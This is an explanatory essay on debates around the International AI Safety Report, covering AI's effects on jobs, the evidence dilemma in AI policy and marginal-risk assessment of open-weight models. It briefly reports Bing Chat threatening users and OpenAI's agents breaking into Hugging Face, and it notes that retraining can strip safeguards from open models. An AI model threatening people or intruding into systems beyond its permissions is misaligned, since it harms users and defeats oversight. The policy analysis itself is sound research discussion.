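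In the same exchange Acemoglu argued that if AI is going to change everyone's life, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He did not want to leave the decision to experts or to competition between companies.

Acemoglu also signed *We Must Act Now*, an open letter published on 13 July 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford organised it with Korinek and two other economists, and more than 200 people signed, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Bengio also signed, as Silicon Canals noted. The signatories say AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.

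The letter is compatible with the 0.66% figure despite the difference in tone, because it contains no forecast of jobs or growth, and a sceptic can agree that something "may" happen. Acemoglu's own comment on the letter was about the need to redirect AI to benefit workers. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed it, told Guggenheim that it was too weak because it set out no principle for governments to follow.

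### Gourinchas, the IMF and Hinton

Both full editions use an estimate from the IMF, Gourinchas's institution, that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Gourinchas is not one of the study's eight authors, so the estimate reflects the IMF's research and not necessarily his own opinion.

They also don't contradict Acemoglu's 4.6%, because the IMF economists counted a job as exposed if AI could do or assist with some of its tasks, whether or not using it would be profitable. An accountant whose software drafts letters to clients has an exposed job but may be in no danger of losing it. In a simulation, the same study found that AI could increase wage inequality between high-income and low-income occupations by 10% within a decade in advanced economies.

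Hinton is much more pessimistic. In September 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that rich people would use AI to replace workers, which would cause massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits. He blamed the economic system, not the technology. Acemoglu would agree that owners' decisions matter, but he thinks governments can change them, and he sees AI as further from being able to do most jobs than Hinton does.

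Hinton has misjudged the timing before. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years. He later conceded he had spoken too broadly. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and Acemoglu stresses this kind of gap between a task and a whole job. But dismissing Hinton's current forecast on those grounds would be a mistake, because AI agents can now do many more of the other tasks in a job.

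### How the Report describes the disagreement

In the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others expected no abrupt change soon. He cited only Acemoglu's 2024 paper for the second view.

Bengio and colleagues dropped the ten-year horizon from this comparison in 2026. They contrast economists who predict modest effects with others who think wages and employment would fall significantly if AI surpassed people at nearly all tasks. Worded this way, the two groups may not disagree, because Acemoglu could accept the second claim and still doubt that AI will get there soon. The 2026 edition gives clearer reasons for the dispute, including disagreement over whether AI will become cheaper than people at almost everything and whether new kinds of work will appear. Acemoglu has asked where those new tasks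 would come from and said nobody yet knows.

The later edition also has better evidence. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no relationship between AI and overall employment, but several others found fewer young people working in the occupations most exposed to AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

One of those studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), now has another year of data. It uses payroll records from ADP, a company that handles wages for other firms, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The study ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could speed up or take over.

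Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% a year earlier. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, so it does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs.

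Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment across all ages rose by about 6% in the sample, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. As of June 2026, there was no mass unemployment.

The results give some support to Acemoglu's distinction between two kinds of AI. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they used it to assist with their work. But this may reflect differences between the occupations more than choices by employers. Customer service, for example, might be easier to automate than nursing.

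Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

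But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing doesn't fully explain it. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations doesn't eliminate the gap either. AI is probably part of the cause, but these data can't show how large a part.

Even a proven effect on young workers would not settle the argument over growth, because the study counts employees, while Acemoglu forecast output per unit of labour and capital. If a firm hires fewer graduates because AI does their work slightly more cheaply, productivity rises little. A firm that doubles its output with the same staff raises productivity a great deal without changing the payroll figures. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast also runs until 2034, and the systems that surprised him were less than a year old when the study's data ended.

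## Which risks to act on, and on what evidence

Governments must decide which AI risks to act on while the evidence about many of them is still thin. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" in the 2026 edition. AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to study the systems' effects. Governments may adopt rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof.

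In 2025, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. The tests did not prove that they would. An attacker would also need materials, and it is unclear how much of an obstacle that still is. The companies released the models with extra safeguards, largely by choice, since most risk management in the industry is voluntary.

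### Two statements from 2024

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* argues that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon, so governments should get ready for the largest risks "well before they materialize". Bengio, Hinton and colleagues first circulated the paper in 2023 and published it in *Science* in May 2024. Five of its 25 authors have been senior advisers: Hinton, Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

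They want governments to require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors deep access to the most advanced models from the start of development. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as aviation companies and medical device makers already do. They also want governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. In *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the University of Oxford's press release for the paper, Russell dismissed the complaint that regulation stifles innovation and said that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies.

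*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on gathering evidence before acting. Five of its 17 signatories have been senior advisers: Percy Liang, Narayanan, Alondra Nelson, Song and Gaël Varoquaux. The signatories wrote it in September 2024, during a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. They argued that if policymakers "pursue highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", but they didn't define either phrase.

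For the meantime, they asked for more research on risks, more transparency from developers, and an early-warning system based on laboratory tests and reports of real misuse. They also wanted researchers and policymakers to draw up a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a specific capability or a proven harm, to suitable responses.

### How far the two positions conflict

Song signed both statements, which overlap more than they appear to. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and that relax if progress slows. Bommasani and colleagues' blueprint has much the same structure. People who disagree about whether AI will soon be able to run large cyberattacks can still agree on what to do if it can.

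The conflict is about what to do while evidence is missing, so it can persist even when both sides agree on the facts. Suppose a developer can't tell whether its new model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, so the uncertainty counts against releasing the model. Under *A Path*, a government would presumably need strong evidence of the risk before blocking the release, though it could require the developer to share its test results.

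The politics of the time made the gap look wider. The newsletter Transformer noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe and opposed SB 1047. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill the same month, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence makes evidence harder to get. Stephen Casper is one of the Report's writers, and David Krueger co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks*. The paper points out that companies hold much of the relevant information. When Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A good record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger,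 for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 signatories of *A Path* had ties to industry that it did not disclose. Liang and Varoquaux, who had both co-founded AI companies, are among the five. A disclaimer added in October 2024 mentioned "unlisted affiliations" without naming them. *A Path* should have disclosed these ties, but they don't make its argument wrong. Narayanan and Nelson also signed the text and are not among the five.

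In July 2025 all 17 signatories and three new co-authors published a successor in *Science* that partly answers these criticisms. They no longer asked for a "high evidentiary standard", and they warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used doubts about the evidence to delay action. They wanted governments to make the major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices to both officials and the public. They also recommended incentives for testing before release, monitoring of harms afterwards, and legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

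Rules like these produce evidence, so a government can adopt them before settling how dangerous AI is. The two groups now largely agree on this. But the 2025 article would not require developers to prove that a model is safe, and it leaves to future work the plan for matching responses to evidence. It lists AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the risks with only partial evidence. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which provided some of the missing evidence.

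### The marginal-risk test

The dispute matters most in practice for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and a developer that publishes them gives up control over how people use the model.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that already posed by closed models or older tools such as web search. Liang, Narayanan, Nelson and Song are among the co-authors. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds little risk, even if the facts are alarming. The paper's test for marginal risk has six steps, which the table applies to sexual images of real people made without their consent.

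| Step | Application to sexual images |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Existing defences | Social media platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removal across platforms |
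| Evidence of added risk | Users can adapt open models to depict a specific person, non-experts can then use them, and real cases have caused clear harm |
| Ease of defending against it | Many models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but a crackdown on specially adapted models is |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | People will go on misusing models that are already out, and may share the images on encrypted platforms |

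Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here and that defending against it would be hard. They also used the framework to assess seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not establish on their own that open models had increased the risk, though this did not show that they were wrong.

They reached the opposite conclusion about using open models to find weaknesses in software. They judged the added risk low because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. They stated their assumptions, including that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024, but it needs checking before anyone relies on it now. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that,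 in a competition, an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they considered it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

Liang has a business interest in this question because he co-founded Together AI, which hosts open models. The finding on sexual images went against that interest.

### Nobody can recall released weights

If a company discovers that its closed model is helping criminals, it can block them, change the model or withdraw it. Once people have copied an open-weight model, its developer can't reliably do any of these things. Hosting sites can take it down, which will stop casual users, but anyone who has a copy can still use or share it. Users can also remove its safeguards by training it further.

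Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues accept this and list it among the distinctive properties of open models. But their fourth step depends heavily on evidence of actual misuse, which often appears only after release. A developer can still act on that evidence if the model is closed, but if it is open, the evidence arrives too late to change the decision to release it. This is a good reason to put more of the burden of proof on developers when the possible harm is severe, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose.

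A second problem, which Bengio and colleagues raise in the 2026 edition, is that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each of ten successive releases raises some risk by 5% compared with what was available before. Each might look acceptable, but together they raise the risk by 63%, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date.

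Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues did not intend the test to settle release decisions on its own. It does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen risks, and they left out AI takeover scenarios. Open models can have large benefits. They let researchers examine how a system works, hospitals keep patient data on their own computers, and people adapt models to languages that the big companies neglect. Keeping weights secret is not a complete defence, because thieves might steal them.

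Developers can gather some of the evidence before release. When OpenAI published open-weight models in August 2025, it reported that it had retrained them for harmful uses and that they still did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker can do the same retraining.

### A gap of months

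The gap between open and closed models has become small. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long open models took to match earlier scores by the leading closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's estimate of a four-month gap for Chinese models. In February, Bengio and colleagues had put the gap between open and closed models at less than a year.

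These are gaps in general test scores, and a particular dangerous ability might spread faster or slower. But if a closed model learns to write effective cyberattacks, defenders may have only about three months before anyone can download a model that does it equally well. The short gap supports both sides of the argument. An open model adds less risk when a closed one with similar abilities is already on sale, but governments also have less time to collect evidence before a release they can't reverse. Rules in one country won't stop a developer in another from publishing its weights.

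*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot, also as a precaution, measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and reduced it before releasing the weights. It is unclear how long the reduction will last. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training. Kimi K3.1 Pro differs from its predecessor mainly in the later stages of training, so a skilled user may be able to restore the model's ability to write exploits.

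### Nelson on risks that compound

Nelson, a sociologist, was deputy director of the White House science office under President Biden. She signed *A Path* and agrees with much of it, but she takes a wider view of safety than testing for one misuse at a time. At the India summit on 20 February 2026, she argued that the danger to democracy and social cohesion comes from many harms happening together. She compared society to people "careening without seatbelts" in a fast car, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

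Her examples included people losing control of their own decisions, chatbots that manipulate users through flattery, and anxiety about jobs. She thought a medical system that gives a wrong diagnosis was in some ways as important as a biological threat. *A Path*, which she signed, lists discrimination first among the risks researchers should study, though she did not mention it on this occasion.

Nelson is right that several harms could each pass a marginal-risk test and still do serious damage together. But she offered no measurements of this at the summit, and it would be hard to separate AI's effect on social cohesion from everything else that affects it. The evidence dilemma therefore applies to her argument as much as to warnings about loss of control.

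She also said that the world needs new democratic institutions for AI, and she counted the Report as one because it gives countries a shared factual basis. She hoped it would give politicians "stronger political spines", and said that guardrails and regulation were the next step. This puts her 2026 position closer to Hinton's and Russell's than a reader of *A Path* might expect.

They differ more on funding. Nelson pointed to the Human Genome Project, which around 1990 set aside 3% of its research budget to study possible harms from genetics. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

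### Varoquaux on ever-larger models

Varoquaux, a researcher at the French institute Inria, co-founded scikit-learn, which is widely used free software for machine learning. He mainly objects to the belief that bigger models are always better, which he criticised in a 2024 paper with Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker. In the slides for a talk, *AI: from tech to public policy*, he argues that this belief plays down progress in how models are designed and trained. Larger models also use more electricity and concentrate power in the few companies that can afford them.

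He supports open source because it spreads innovation and can help reduce bias, and he warns that legal liability could end it. But he thinks open source no longer sets the direction of the field, since the largest models cost too much to train. On this view, publishing weights does only a little to spread power if a few rich companies decide which models exist.

The 2026 edition partly supports him. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from work after the initial training and from extra computing when people use a model, and less from size alone. But they find that larger training runs still help, and the extra computing during use needs electricity too.

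Varoquaux has said little in public about the Report. He says his talk presents the main messages of three works, including the interim edition, along with his personal views. He sorts risks into nearly the same three groups as the Report, but does not say whether he thinks the Report got the balance right. His own list gives discrimination, privacy, intellectual property and carbon emissions the same prominence as cybercrime and biological threats.

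### What the 2026 edition left out

The 2026 edition dropped most of that first group. According to a footnote, its scope is narrower than in 2025, when the Report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It now concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It still covers jobs and human autonomy, which is why Nelson could praise its breadth.

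Bengio writes in his foreword that he narrowed the Report because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower Report would complement other work, including that of the UN's scientific panel. He says he consulted extensively before making the change, but doesn't say with whom or whether anyone objected.

The first reason doesn't fully explain the choice. The Report still covers scams and sexual deepfakes, and Bengio and colleagues say such harms are well documented. Bias is also well documented and can appear in the newest models as well as older ones. The second reason is stronger, because two international bodies gain little by reviewing the same studies.

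But the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published nothing when the 2026 edition came out, and the General Assembly appointed its members only that month. The panel's *Preliminary Report* followed in July and covers seven areas, including human rights and democracy, the environment, and child safety. This also partly meets what Ciarán Seoighe had asked of the interim edition. Privacy and copyright don't have their own headings, though the panel may cover them under others.

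The UN panel's work overlaps considerably with the Report's, since the panel also covers security, the economy and the reliability of AI systems. Its members warn, much as the Report does, that by the time evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it. Bengio co-chairs the panel, which should make the two easier to coordinate but also gives one person a large influence over both.

No senior adviser appears to have commented publicly on the loss of the four subjects. Nelson came closest in India, a few weeks after the edition appeared. She said she stayed involved because the Report covered a broad set of risks, and was "really gratified" that it still did. Lee Tiedrich, another adviser, was chairing the discussion and agreed, but neither of them mentioned what the Report had dropped.

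At the same event, Bengio suggested an extra step between the Report and political decisions, in which scientists would set out reasonable policy options and their likely consequences without recommending one. That would resemble the blueprint in *A Path*. Someone would still have to judge when the evidence was strong enough to trigger a response. Bommasani calls the Report the best available synthesis of evidence in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), but argues that no institution yet works to bring AI scientists to a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, to take on that task, and doubts that the UN panel's role is secure after President Trump's remarks at the United Nations in September 2025.
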